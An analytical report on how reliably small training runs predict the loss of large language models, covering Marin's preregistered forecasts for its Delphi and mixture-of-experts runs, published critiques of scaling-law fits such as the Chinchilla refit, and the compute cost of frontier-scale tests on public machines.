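Marin next forecast results for mixture-of-experts models. These contain many separate blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so only a small fraction of the parameters are active for each token. The first model had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and was trained on a trillion tokens. Training again took about 10^23 FLOP, on Google-designed AI chips called TPUs.

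The team preregistered a loss of 2.252, according to *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026). The final loss was within 1 per cent of that, or between about 2.23 and 2.27. According to a summary published with Liang's post, the loss was lower than forecast, which would put it between about 2.23 and 2.252.

Even a 1 per cent error in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute, because loss changes slowly with compute. Suppose the scaling curve has a floor of 1.70 and an exponent c of 0.15 (made-up values), and passes through a loss of 2.25 at 10^23 FLOP. Lowering the loss by 1 per cent would then take about 30 per cent more training compute, and lowering it by 0.2 per cent would take about 6 per cent more. These compute differences are small beside an extrapolation factor of 300, but a 1 per cent error would hide most differences between two good recipes.

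For the 129-billion-parameter run, Hall reports a theoretical speed-up of 6.7 times over the Delphi recipe, but 3.6 times in practice because the new design used the chips less efficiently. One team therefore cut the compute needed to reach a given loss severalfold within months, and the constants fitted for Delphi do not apply to the team's newer recipe.

Snowball, released in October 2026, has 67 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active. It was trained on 10 trillion tokens, or 5,000 per active parameter, against 25 for the largest Delphi model. Developers often train small models on far more text than is efficient because they are cheaper to run afterwards. A scaling law that works at the most efficient ratio may fail at an extreme one, so Snowball was a test under quite different conditions. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Snowball also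 finished within 1 per cent of its loss target and that neither run had any loss spikes.

The two runs' losses cannot be compared, because Snowball's training text contained more code, which is easier to predict. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) estimates that the finished Snowball model is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Snowball used about a tenth of the training compute of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, but beats it on the tests Marin chose for the larger model's launch.

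| Run | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute | Error of the loss forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Delphi model | 25 billion | 628 billion | 25 | 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.2% |
| 129-billion-parameter model | 16 billion | 1 trillion | 63 | 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP | Under 1% |
| Snowball | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 5,000 | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | Under 1% |
| 535-billion-parameter model | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 780 | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | Unconfirmed |

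### The 535-billion-parameter run

In August 2026 Marin started a run more than 20 times larger than any of these. The model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and trained on 18 trillion tokens. The run used 768 NVIDIA GB200 chips, the Blackwell type also used in the Horizon supercomputer in Texas. The chips became available on 15 July, and Dial describes a plan of about 25 days to prepare, 80 days to train and 15 days in reserve before a December deadline. Training finished on 5 November.

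The rule of six gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. It leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another, which adds several per cent for this design. The total is therefore around 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventh of outside estimates for GPT-4. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls this the largest open and live training run in history. Apertus used about two and a half times as much compute, so the claim holds only if size is measured in parameters or if "live" rules out Apertus.

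Running 768 chips for 80 days takes about 1.47 million GPU-hours. At a peak speed of 2,500 teraFLOPS each, the chips could in theory have performed 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, which puts utilisation at about 20 per cent. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) reports a similar figure of 21.5 per cent. The two need not match exactly, since 80 days is a round number and the team kept improving its software.

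Utilisation was low partly because mixture-of-experts models move a lot of data between chips. Marin used 64 chips in each rack, and a chip can send data at 900 gigabytes a second within its rack but at only 50 to other racks. In Marin's original method, every chip collects the expert weights it needs before each calculation. Marin first planned a model with 360 billion parameters, the largest that fitted in one rack with this method. It then switched to leaving the experts in place and sending the tokens to them, which made room for about 50 per cent more parameters with the same number active.

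Under the new method, each expert could accept only a fixed number of tokens at a time, and the software dropped any surplus. Wojdyla puts the loss at 3.4 per cent of token-to-expert assignments. This matters for forecasting because a small model on a few chips may drop a different share, in which case the small runs and the large one do not follow quite the same recipe.

During the month of preparation, the team found other faults that could have been mistaken for a failure of scaling. In about one run in ten, an incorrect calculation occasionally made the weights in the model's output layer collapse in size. Another problem appeared only when the team raised the learning rate slightly. They saw it in a test model trained with 9 × 10^18 FLOP, which would take an H100 about six hours. At the normal rate, the largest spike in one measure of the training updates was 6 times the typical value.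 It was 60 times the typical value at a rate 20 per cent higher, and 700 times at a rate 40 per cent higher. A tester who trained only at the normal rate would not have known that a small increase could cause such large spikes.

Marin also published a forecast for this run, predicting the model's score on Paloma, a public collection of texts from many sources that researchers use to measure loss. Paloma is a better choice than the private code on which OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss, because anyone with the model's weights can repeat the measurement. The largest run used to make the forecast was 300 times smaller than this one, so it took about 9 × 10^21 FLOP.

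Open Athena's announcement on 2 September, about two weeks into the run, gives neither the predicted score nor a margin of error. It links to the project's tracker for the run, GitHub issue 8435. Hall wrote the next day that the run was in line with the team's predictions, but most of the training was still to come. The final error is unconfirmed, so Marin's largest run cannot yet count as a forecasting success or failure.

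### Changes during the run

Even a very small error would be hard to interpret, because Marin changed the recipe during training. Dial's chart of the training loss marks a switch to different software for sending tokens to experts, an update to the data mixture, and the start of a second data phase. It also marks two increases in the amount of text the model can take in at once (its context length), from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000.

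Some of these changes may have been planned. Developers commonly save their best data for the end of training and lengthen the context late. A planned change doesn't harm a test if the small runs include it at the same relative point in training. An unplanned change can harm the test because the scaling law doesn't account for it. The new software could affect the loss as well as the speed if it drops a different share of tokens.

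Open Athena said that the team would keep improving the model during the run, and that the forecast would therefore serve as a "lower bound on performance". This means the final loss should be no higher than the forecast.

A ceiling is much easier to meet than a point forecast. Suppose the predicted loss was 2.00 and the actual loss was 1.94 (made-up values). The scaling law may have been accurate, with mid-run improvements lowering the loss by 0.06. It may have been too pessimistic by 0.06, with the improvements having no effect. Or it may have been too optimistic by 0.04, with the improvements lowering the loss by 0.10. All three count as success, and the result can't show which one happened. Only a loss above 2.00 would clearly count against the forecast, and the team worked throughout the run to prevent that.

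Marin had good reasons for accepting this. Dial lists the team's first goal as training the best possible model by December, and its second as showing that it could train large mixture-of-experts models stably and predictably. When the two conflict, a team with a deadline and a very large gift of chips will naturally choose to improve the model. Most groups that get this much computing power will be in the same position, so a forecast for a flagship model will usually be a compromised test.

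### What a cleaner test would need

The simplest remedy is to freeze everything before the large run starts: the data mixture and its order, the software, the learning-rate schedule and any planned changes. The team would have to leave known improvements unused for months, which is hard to justify on a machine this expensive.

A remedy that takes less compute is to keep a control. If the team wants to change the data after 80 per cent of the run, it can save a copy of the model and finish training that copy on the original recipe. The forecast then applies to the copy, and the team can release the improved version. For the 535-billion-parameter run, this would have added about 295,000 GPU-hours. The team could instead train a separate model on a fixed recipe with a tenth of the compute, which would take about 147,000 GPU-hours at the same utilisation. This would reduce the extrapolation factor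 from 300 to 30, but the result would be much easier to interpret.

The forecast should also come with a range and a statement of what would count as failure in either direction. Standard confidence intervals are a poor way to set that range because, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, they are too narrow when a forecast extends to more compute than the fitted runs used. A team can get a more realistic range by testing its forecasts on runs it already has, for example by hiding the largest of its small runs, predicting their results from the rest and measuring the error.

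The small runs need to vary in the right way as well. Many studies train every small model with the same number of tokens per parameter. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that this makes the fit unreliable. The reason is visible in the formula. If D is always k times N, and the exponents a and b are equal, the scaling law becomes:

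L = E + (A + B/k^a)/N^a

The runs then determine only the sum in brackets, not how much of the loss comes from the model's size and how much from a shortage of data. A forecast at the same ratio may still be accurate, but one at a different ratio is close to guesswork. Delphi avoided this by training several sizes at each budget. The problem matters more for models like Snowball and the 535-billion-parameter one, whose ratios are far from the most efficient value.

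Finally, a cleaner test would preserve the training data. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) explains how Marin built the mixture for its largest run. The team started with 152 open datasets, removed duplicates and benchmark answers, and sorted the rest into 200 groups by topic and quality. It then trained just over 1,000 small models to decide how often to draw on each group. Marin publishes the code and the results of those small runs but does not republish the datasets. If an owner removes some documents, the next person to run the code gets slightly different data. Held acknowledges that the dataset therefore cannot be reproduced exactly, and accepts this out of respect for the people who made the data. A trusted archive that kept a sealed copy for auditors would solve most of the problem, if the licences allowed it.

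### Who supplied the chips

Marin's tests are independent of the frontier developers in that its own staff choose the recipe, train the models and publish the results, but the tests do not run on public compute. Google's TPU Research Cloud, which lends the company's chips to researchers, supported Marin's earlier work. The GB200 chips for the 535-billion-parameter run came through a one-year computing grant from the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the charity of NVIDIA's chief executive and his wife. CoreWeave, a cloud company, delivered the chips.

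Both donors have a stake in the subject. Google makes scaling claims itself. NVIDIA's sales depend heavily on the belief that more computing power will keep producing better models, so a well-run public test that failed to support this belief would be awkward for the company. The donors also get publicity. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025), which a Google product manager wrote with Marin's co-founder, presents the project as the first fully open model built with Google's JAX software. Liang has commercial interests too. The biography for his conference talk *Marin* (Liang, 2026) lists him as a co-founder of Together AI, which sells computing for AI models.

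Donors are more likely to affect which tests are run than what the tests find, and none of this is evidence that a donor has influenced a result. A team that needs another gift next year has a reason to prefer building ambitious models to running experiments that might embarrass a supporter, and it may not notice the preference. Brundage and colleagues wanted financially disinterested parties to check the industry's claims, and Marin is not fully disinterested because it relies on Google and the Huang family for its chips.

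The terms of donated compute can also damage an experiment directly. Marin began its 32-billion-parameter run on spare TPUs that Google could take back at any time, and later had to move to an older type of chip, so a forecast would have been of little use. Hall says the team depended at the time on borrowed infrastructure and whatever spare computing power it could find.

Marin's open logs partly address the concern that it might shade a result to please a donor, because it would have to do so in public. Each figure in the Delphi release comes with its underlying data and links to the training logs, and outsiders could watch the loss of the 535-billion-parameter model while it trained. They can also check the final loss. Measuring it on 100 million tokens would take about three H100 GPU-hours, although the model only fits on two or more eight-chip servers.

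Researchers can also use the released models to study new questions. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* uses Delphi models to study whether the early part of a further training run on mathematics predicts the run's final loss. With a closed model, only the developer could attempt this. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) claims that anyone can retrace or reproduce the training. Retracing is realistic, but reproducing a large run takes more than logs, because the data may have changed and few people have enough chips.

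Openness therefore protects against false reporting much better than against a biased choice of questions, because logs don't include experiments that a team decided not to propose. Protection against false reporting is probably enough for Delphi, since the forecast was precise, the recipe was fixed and the result is easy to check. A public machine would be a real improvement for claims that a donor would rather not see tested.

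Delphi would not need a large award. Training five model sizes at each of five budgets between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP would take about 1,500 H100 GPU-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, and the 10^23 FLOP run would take about 70,000. A British award on the scale of the Innovator call, which offered up to 150,000 GPU-hours, would cover the whole test and leave room for mistakes. The 535-billion-parameter run would be harder to fit within a public award. It would have occupied about a fifth of Horizon for 80 days. At the 20 per cent utilisation Marin achieved, it needed 1.47 million GPU-hours, 50 per cent more than the largest early award on that machine. That award would have been enough at 40 per cent utilisation. The engineering is possible on public machines. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes it for a model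 with about a trillion parameters.

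## How far small runs can be trusted to predict large ones

An ordinary public award pays for training runs of roughly 10^21 to 10^23 FLOP, while frontier developers train at 10^25 and above. A team with such an award has to extrapolate to draw conclusions about frontier scale, so the award's value depends on how reliable extrapolation is. Marin's Delphi forecast was accurate to within 0.2 per cent at an extrapolation factor of 300, which shows that a careful team can extrapolate well. However, studies published since 2024 show that errors are easy to make, and some of the most useful of these studies needed no training runs.

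### Two curves that agree on the small runs

Suppose a team trains models of the best size for 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP and fits the power law with a floor, L(C) = E + k/C^c. Two curves fit the results about equally well (all values are made up). Curve A has E = 1.70 and c = 0.15, and curve B has E = 1.80 and c = 0.17.

| Training compute | Loss on curve A | Loss on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | 2.971 | 2.976 |
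| 10^20 FLOP | 2.600 | 2.595 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 2.337 | 2.337 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2.151 | 2.163 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 2.019 | 2.046 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.926 | 1.966 |

The two curves never differ by more than 0.005 on the three small runs, which is less than the scatter in real losses. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used random noise of 0.01 to 0.05 in some of its simulations to match the scatter in published scaling experiments. With three ordinary runs, a researcher therefore could not tell the two curves apart.

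At 100 times the compute of the largest small run, the curves differ in loss by almost 0.03, and at 1,000 times they differ by 0.04. These gaps correspond to large differences in compute. Curve A reaches a loss of 1.95 at about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, while curve B reaches it at 3.6 times that compute. Curve A reaches 1.80 at about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but curve B never falls that low.

The curves separate because they have different values of E, the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows. Curve B's floor is 0.10 higher than curve A's. At 10^20 FLOP, the loss above the floor is 0.900 on curve A and 0.795 on curve B, a difference that almost exactly cancels the gap between the floors. At 10^24 FLOP, those amounts have shrunk to 0.226 and 0.166, and their difference cancels only 0.06 of the gap. With still more compute, both amounts shrink towards zero and the gap between the curves approaches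 the full 0.10. A long extrapolation therefore depends most on E, which small runs measure worst because none of them comes near the floor. Even at 10^21 FLOP, curve A is 0.64 above its floor.

### The faulty Chinchilla fit

In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to demonstrate its advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. The work behind that advice produced the best-known scaling law. DeepMind had trained more than 400 smaller models and analysed them in three ways. It followed models of fixed size as they trained on more tokens, compared different sizes at the same compute (the fixed-compute method), and fitted all five constants of the loss formula at once (the direct fit). The direct fit gave noticeably different advice from the other two.

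Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) tried to repeat the direct fit using data read from a chart in DeepMind's paper. Each dot's position gave a model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs this way and fitted the formula to 240, leaving out five outliers.

Their constants differed from DeepMind's, most importantly in E, which was 1.82 instead of 1.69, with a standard error of 0.03. They found two causes. DeepMind had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, DeepMind had averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them, and the smaller numbers made its fitting program stop before it found the best values. One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed this.

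The same fault produced implausibly narrow error bars. DeepMind estimated its uncertainty by refitting the formula to many resampled versions of the data, but each refit stopped close to where it started, so the results barely varied. The published range for the exponent that sets the best model size was 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues got a range about 50 times wider and calculated that a range as narrow as DeepMind's would have required about 600,000 training runs.

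Anyone who followed the faulty fit would have trained on about 70 tokens per parameter. DeepMind used 20 for Chinchilla, in line with its other two analyses, and the corrected fit also gives about 20. The effect on loss forecasts is hard to see at small scale. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the losses predicted by DeepMind's unrounded formula and the corrected one agree to within 0.001. If model size and data grow equally, the predictions differ by 0.025 at 100 times the compute and by 0.042 at 1,000 times, with DeepMind's formula predicting the lower loss.

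### Whether the original advice survived

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also reused the existing data in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), and concluded that developers can still rely on about 20 tokens per parameter. They applied a standard formula to the architectures listed in DeepMind's paper and got parameter counts that differed from the stated ones for all 50 models, by as much as 15.2 per cent. Refitting the law with the alternative counts did not meaningfully change the recommended ratio.

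The researchers then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the recommended ratio but kept it constant as compute grew. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters for every model made the ratio rise or fall with compute, because this changes the counts of small models proportionally more than those of large ones. Shifts of up to 40 million parameters, almost the size of the smallest model, moved the fitted exponent for model size from 0.199 to 0.481.

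The study is good evidence for the advice but much weaker evidence for loss forecasts. In the same experiment, E went from 1.565 to 1.897, which Schaeffer and colleagues describe as a gentle rise. That may be fair for choosing a model size, because E doesn't affect the best ratio. For forecasting a large model's loss, though, a shift of 0.33 would be very large, more than three times the difference between the floors of curves A and B.

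### Why the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws disagreed

Before Chinchilla, developers mostly followed a scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. It implied that the best model size grows with compute to the power 0.73, whereas DeepMind put the exponent at about 0.5. With 100 times the compute, a developer following Kaplan's law would train a model 29 times larger on 3.5 times the data, while one following DeepMind's would increase both tenfold. Both teams had fitted smooth curves to real training runs, so nobody could tell from the quality of the fit which was right.

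Tomer Porian and colleagues trained new models in 2024 to find out what had gone wrong. By changing one decision at a time, they could reproduce either result. Three decisions explained most of the gap: which parameters and operations to count, how long to spend raising the learning rate at the start of training, and whether to retune the settings for each model size. All three matter most for small models. The output layer's share of a model, for example, shrinks from large to negligible as the model grows. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, including that layer in the count roughly doubled one fitted exponent, from 0.072 to 0.152.

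This investigation used little compute compared with training the models it concerned. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) reports that Porian's team fitted each law to 16 runs, using models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and at most 14 billion tokens. A run with the largest model and the most data would take about 7.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or 53 GPU-hours on H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation. Sixteen runs of that size would take about 850 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of a British Gateway award.

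### What 51 papers left out

Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that most could not be reproduced from what they disclosed. Forty-five of the papers gave a fitted law, but only 28 described how it was fitted, 19 released analysis code and 17 released scores or models. Most of the papers that reported how many data points they used had fewer than 50. Only 13 involved training a model with more than 2 billion parameters. The papers did not agree on how far a scaling law can be extrapolated.

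To see how much the missing details matter, Li and colleagues fitted scaling laws to the reconstructed Chinchilla data, to Porian's runs and to their own models, which ranged from 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Training a billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 84 GPU-hours, so a university can do dozens of such runs. The team used the University of Washington's cluster.

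Some of the refits nearly reproduced the experimenter's assumptions. When Li and colleagues fitted the law only to models trained on 18 or fewer tokens per parameter, the best ratio came out below 18 for budgets above 10^22 FLOP, and it came out above 22 when they used only models with at least 22. Starting the fitting program from DeepMind's published constants produced a law almost identical to DeepMind's, even though a wider search found one that fitted the data better. Dropping every model above about 100 million parameters also changed the result substantially.

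Other choices were harmless. For example, using the rule of six instead of a detailed count of operations made no visible difference. A checker can therefore use the rule with some confidence, but should ask for the starting values of the fit as well as the losses of every run.

### How many fits the same runs allow

In October, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found in *Ambiguous Fits* that very different curves can fit the same runs almost equally well. A better search should help when a fitting program stops at a poor answer, but it doesn't remove this ambiguity. They used four real scaling ladders: 123 of DeepMind's Chinchilla runs, 133 that Meta trained for Llama 3, 149 from Apple, and the 81 small runs from Delphi. For each ladder, they ran the standard direct fit, then searched for other sets of constants that fitted at least as well and gave the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times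 the largest run's compute.

The most optimistic and most pessimistic of these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder, in the compute needed to reach a target loss. That is too much uncertainty for planning a large run sensibly. With an exponent c of 0.15, 14 times the compute reduces the part of the loss above E by about a third, and 146 times reduces it by about half.

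These factors overstate the error a competent team should expect. Mlodozeniec and Frei were looking for extremes, and part of the spread arose because the standard fit was poor, with a fitting error 2 to 180 per cent above the lowest possible value. A more thorough search usually narrowed the range. In one artificial example, two curves within 1 per cent of the best fit differed 74.6-fold, but they had generated the data from two joined power laws to make the fit ambiguous. For the real ladders, the computation needed to determine how much ambiguity remains after a perfect search was too large for them to run.

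Delphi includes large runs, so forecasts made from its small runs can be checked. Marin's forecast for 10^23 FLOP was almost exactly right, but other fits to the same small runs were about as good and gave very different predictions. The team may have had a sound way of choosing among them or may have been lucky, and one forecast is not enough to tell which. The range given with a preregistered forecast should therefore cover the predictions of all the fits that are about equally good.

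### How small the small runs can be

Training many tiny models is the least compute-intensive way to get more evidence. Li and colleagues had found that laws based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that poor tuning is the cause. They trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, fitted a law to the best result at each size and amount of data, and tested it on models of up to 268 million parameters. The largest test model took 64 times the compute of the largest model in the fit.

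Each model's configuration consisted of seven randomly drawn training settings, including the learning rate and batch size (the amount of text processed before the parameters are adjusted). With four configurations at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 16 the pattern was still too noisy to fit, and with 64 it was clear but extrapolated poorly. The law predicted the larger models accurately only with 256. Small models are hard to tune because good settings are rare. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of configurations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

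A search like this takes little compute. Trying 256 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes takes about a third as much compute as training a single billion-parameter model. By the rule of six, the entire search on the main set of models took about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 2,500 H100 GPU-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. The real chip time would be higher, because tiny models cannot use a modern chip's full capacity.

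Even with good tuning, long extrapolations remained unreliable. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with independent samples of 128 runs at each of the four sizes. The resulting laws agreed near the data, but their values of E, the floor, varied widely, and so did their predictions far from the data. Assumptions about E also affected a comparison of two designs that differ in where the model rescales its internal signals. The design that did worse in the experiments appeared to overtake the other at large scale when each had its own E, but not when both shared one.

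### Errors in choosing the model size

Czech and colleagues, most of whom work at Open Athena, examined the fixed-compute method in March 2026. Leading developers have used it widely because it looks simple. At each compute level, a team trains models of several sizes, plots their losses and fits a parabola. The team takes the lowest point of each parabola as the best model size for that budget, then draws a straight line through these points on logarithmic axes to estimate the best size for a much larger budget.

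The real curve is not a parabola, and if the exponents for size and data differ, it is steeper on one side, so the fitted parabola's lowest point is not the true one. Teams also have to guess which sizes to try, and often test too many on one side of the best. If that mistake grows with compute, the fitted line has the wrong slope, and the error increases the further the line is extended beyond the data. Czech and colleagues tested the method on noise-free losses generated from DeepMind's published law. With a wide range of sizes, it underestimated the best number of tokens at 10^24 FLOP by about 5 per cent. Errors approached 35 per cent for a law with more unequal exponents and badly centred sizes.

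They also took data on Meta's Llama 3 runs from a published chart. Compared with a direct fit, the fixed-compute method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 per cent for the largest Llama 3 model, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. They estimated that this error wasted 6.5 per cent of that compute, or $1.4 million. The dollar figure appears to assume the H100's listed speed with sparsity. Using the peak speed without sparsity and keeping the other assumptions gives about $2.8 million. When they removed runs that were badly placed or showed no clear lowest point, the two methods almost agreed.

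An error of 60 per cent in the data wasted only 6.5 per cent of the compute because loss changes little near the best size. This explains why advice such as 20 tokens per parameter can remain useful despite so many faults in the analysis. Loss forecasts don't have this tolerance for error. When Czech and colleagues ran direct fits on one set of Chinchilla runs, E ranged from 1.83 to 1.91 depending on how the program measured error. With DeepMind's own value included, published estimates of E from essentially the same experiments range from 1.69 to 1.91.

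### Where the recent studies disagree

The most basic disagreement is over whether the formula is correct. Czech and colleagues assume it is and that the main task is to fit it properly. In November, Zhao and Ren (2026) argued in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* that it holds exactly only in the limit of very large models and datasets. On their account, a model learns many patterns at different rates, so the loss is a sum of several power laws and the curve bends, and the best split between parameters and data drifts as compute grows. If they are right, even a perfect fit of the standard formula will give wrong predictions when extrapolated far enough.

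Adding more power laws to the formula also makes it harder to fit reliably. Over a narrow range of small runs, two terms with similar exponents look almost identical, so a little noise can change how the program divides the loss between them. Zhao and Ren reduce this problem by fitting the differences between successive losses first, which removes E from that stage. On the Chinchilla runs, they report that their corrections cut the extra loss from choosing the wrong model size at high compute by up to 76.4 per cent. That result supports the idea of drift, but it comes from runs far below frontier scale, where other errors can look like drift. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same experiments and found that the best ratio was close to constant.

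Researchers also disagree about what makes small experiments unreliable. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable scaling law from each, while Porian's team found that the way parameters were counted explained part of the Kaplan discrepancy. The two results may be compatible, because Lourie and colleagues tested their laws fairly close to the data, and the error from miscounting grows as a law is extrapolated further. Li and colleagues were surprised to find that including every learning rate they had tried gave nearly the same law as keeping only the best. But they varied far fewer settings than Lourie and colleagues, over a narrower range, so their worst runs were probably not very bad.

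Czech and colleagues are the most optimistic about fitting. They show that for any given pair of exponents, simple algebra gives the best values of the other three constants. The program then searches over two numbers instead of five, so it is much less likely to stop at a poor fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei reply that this shortcut does not work with the usual error measure, which in their experience extrapolates better. A better search also cannot show which of several equally good fits is right. Lourie and colleagues found the same instability in E with new training runs and careful tuning, which favours Mlodozeniec and Frei on that point.

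### Using public models in place of new runs

A tester can avoid training by studying models that already exist. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this with about 100 public models from many developers. They condensed each model's scores on standard benchmarks into a few numbers that describe its general ability. Within a family of models built in the same way, these numbers rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute, but some families get more ability from the same compute than others. They then fitted S-shaped curves that predict performance on harder tasks from general ability.

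The method costs little because it only requires running models, not training them, and it covers a much wider range of scale than most research groups could train. It can also forecast the performance of future models. Ruan and colleagues preregistered predictions and later checked them against models released after their paper.

An observational law cannot show what would happen if a developer changed only the compute. As with the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published, outsiders cannot fully separate the effect of compute from that of better data and recipes. Ruan and colleagues stress that their predictions rest on benchmark scores, not training FLOP. Outsiders can therefore use the predictions to test a claim that models with certain ordinary scores will succeed at a harder task, but not a claim that ten times the compute will produce those scores.

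Researchers also cannot determine E or the exponents of a developer's loss curve from public models, because the models use different tokenisers and training text. Lourie and colleagues note that models with equal loss have similar abilities only when the training data are the same. Developers also seldom release models that turned out badly, so a recipe that stopped improving with scale might never appear among the public ones.

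### Where more compute would change the answer

For runs below about 10^21 FLOP, or 700 H100 GPU-hours each, publishing fuller results would usually help more than training another set of models. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the most influential scaling law without training any models, and could have done so sooner if DeepMind had published a table of its losses. Meta's and Apple's ladders already extend to 10^22 FLOP and beyond, so a new small ladder is worth paying for when it tests a new training recipe or tunes its models much more thoroughly than earlier ladders did.

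New runs are most informative where the gap between the plausible curves is large compared with the noise. In the example at the start of this section, curves A and B differ by only 0.012 at 10^22 FLOP. If losses scatter by 0.01, a single run of 7,000 GPU-hours could easily favor the wrong curve. At 10^23 FLOP the difference is 0.026, and one run of 70,000 GPU-hours would probably identify the right one. Averaging four runs at 10^22 FLOP would halve the random error and take only 28,000 GPU-hours, but it would not help if all four shared a fault, such as a badly chosen learning rate.

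Public compute is most useful for single large runs of about 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, each done after a ladder of well-tuned smaller runs and a published forecast of the large run's result. Predicting the results of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP or more means extrapolating by a factor of at least 100, even from a 10^23 run, and the developer already has much of the missing evidence. Meta published its Llama 3 ladder only as a chart. A table of those losses, with the settings of each run and the final model's loss on the same text, would let outsiders directly check the extrapolation to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

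## What a frontier-scale test would cost and who could pay

A government that did not want to rely on extrapolation could pay for a test at frontier scale. Outsiders could only guess how much compute that would take until December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of its recent models took less than people had assumed. A few public budgets could therefore cover a test of that size, though the largest models probably took several times more compute.

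### How large frontier runs are

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure comes from the December post in which Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, and he credits the low compute use to rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

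The statement does not rule out much larger runs. It covers only most of the released models, and Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of training compute on the forum LessWrong, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could still have used more. It also excludes the three unreleased models on Anthropic's loss curve. 机器之心 describes the figure as the compute of a single training run, so it excludes experiments. Nesov thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI both train older models further and release them as new ones. The total for such a model depends on whether the developer counts the earlier training.

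Only outside guesses are available for the larger models. Nesov supposes 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 and guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for a bigger model whose initial training Anthropic has put off until January 2027. Such guesses can be far off. He had put the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and after the disclosure he reworked his estimate using about a quarter of that figure.

Other developers usually keep their training compute secret. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, believes that his company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, comparable models elsewhere took more compute, but past trends are a poor guide to how much more. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used to train each numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times the compute of the one before. Based on outside estimates for GPT-4, that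 pattern would have put GPT-5 at about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, but GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expects growth to resume, and in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) it projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A government planning a test should probably treat 10^26 FLOP as the lower end of the current frontier and 10^27 as the upper end.

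Whether a test is feasible depends on whether it requires 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer would take about four months to complete the smaller run but more than three years to complete the larger one, by which time the machine would be old and the claim out of date.

A public team that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP using a published recipe would get a weaker model than a recent Claude model trained with the same compute, because Anthropic keeps secret the methods that made its training so efficient. This matters less for a scaling test, which measures whether loss follows the forecast as compute grows. But Anthropic's disclosure does narrow what such a test can explain, because if much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, a run with a fixed recipe examines only part of what has made frontier models better.

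### The price of a run

NVIDIA's H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The table uses that price and an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent. The last column shows how long the run would take on all 5,448 chips of Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI machine.

| Training compute | A run of about this size | H100 GPU-hours | Rental cost | Time on the whole of Isambard-AI |
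|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | Largest Delphi model | 70,000 | $0.2 million | 13 hours |
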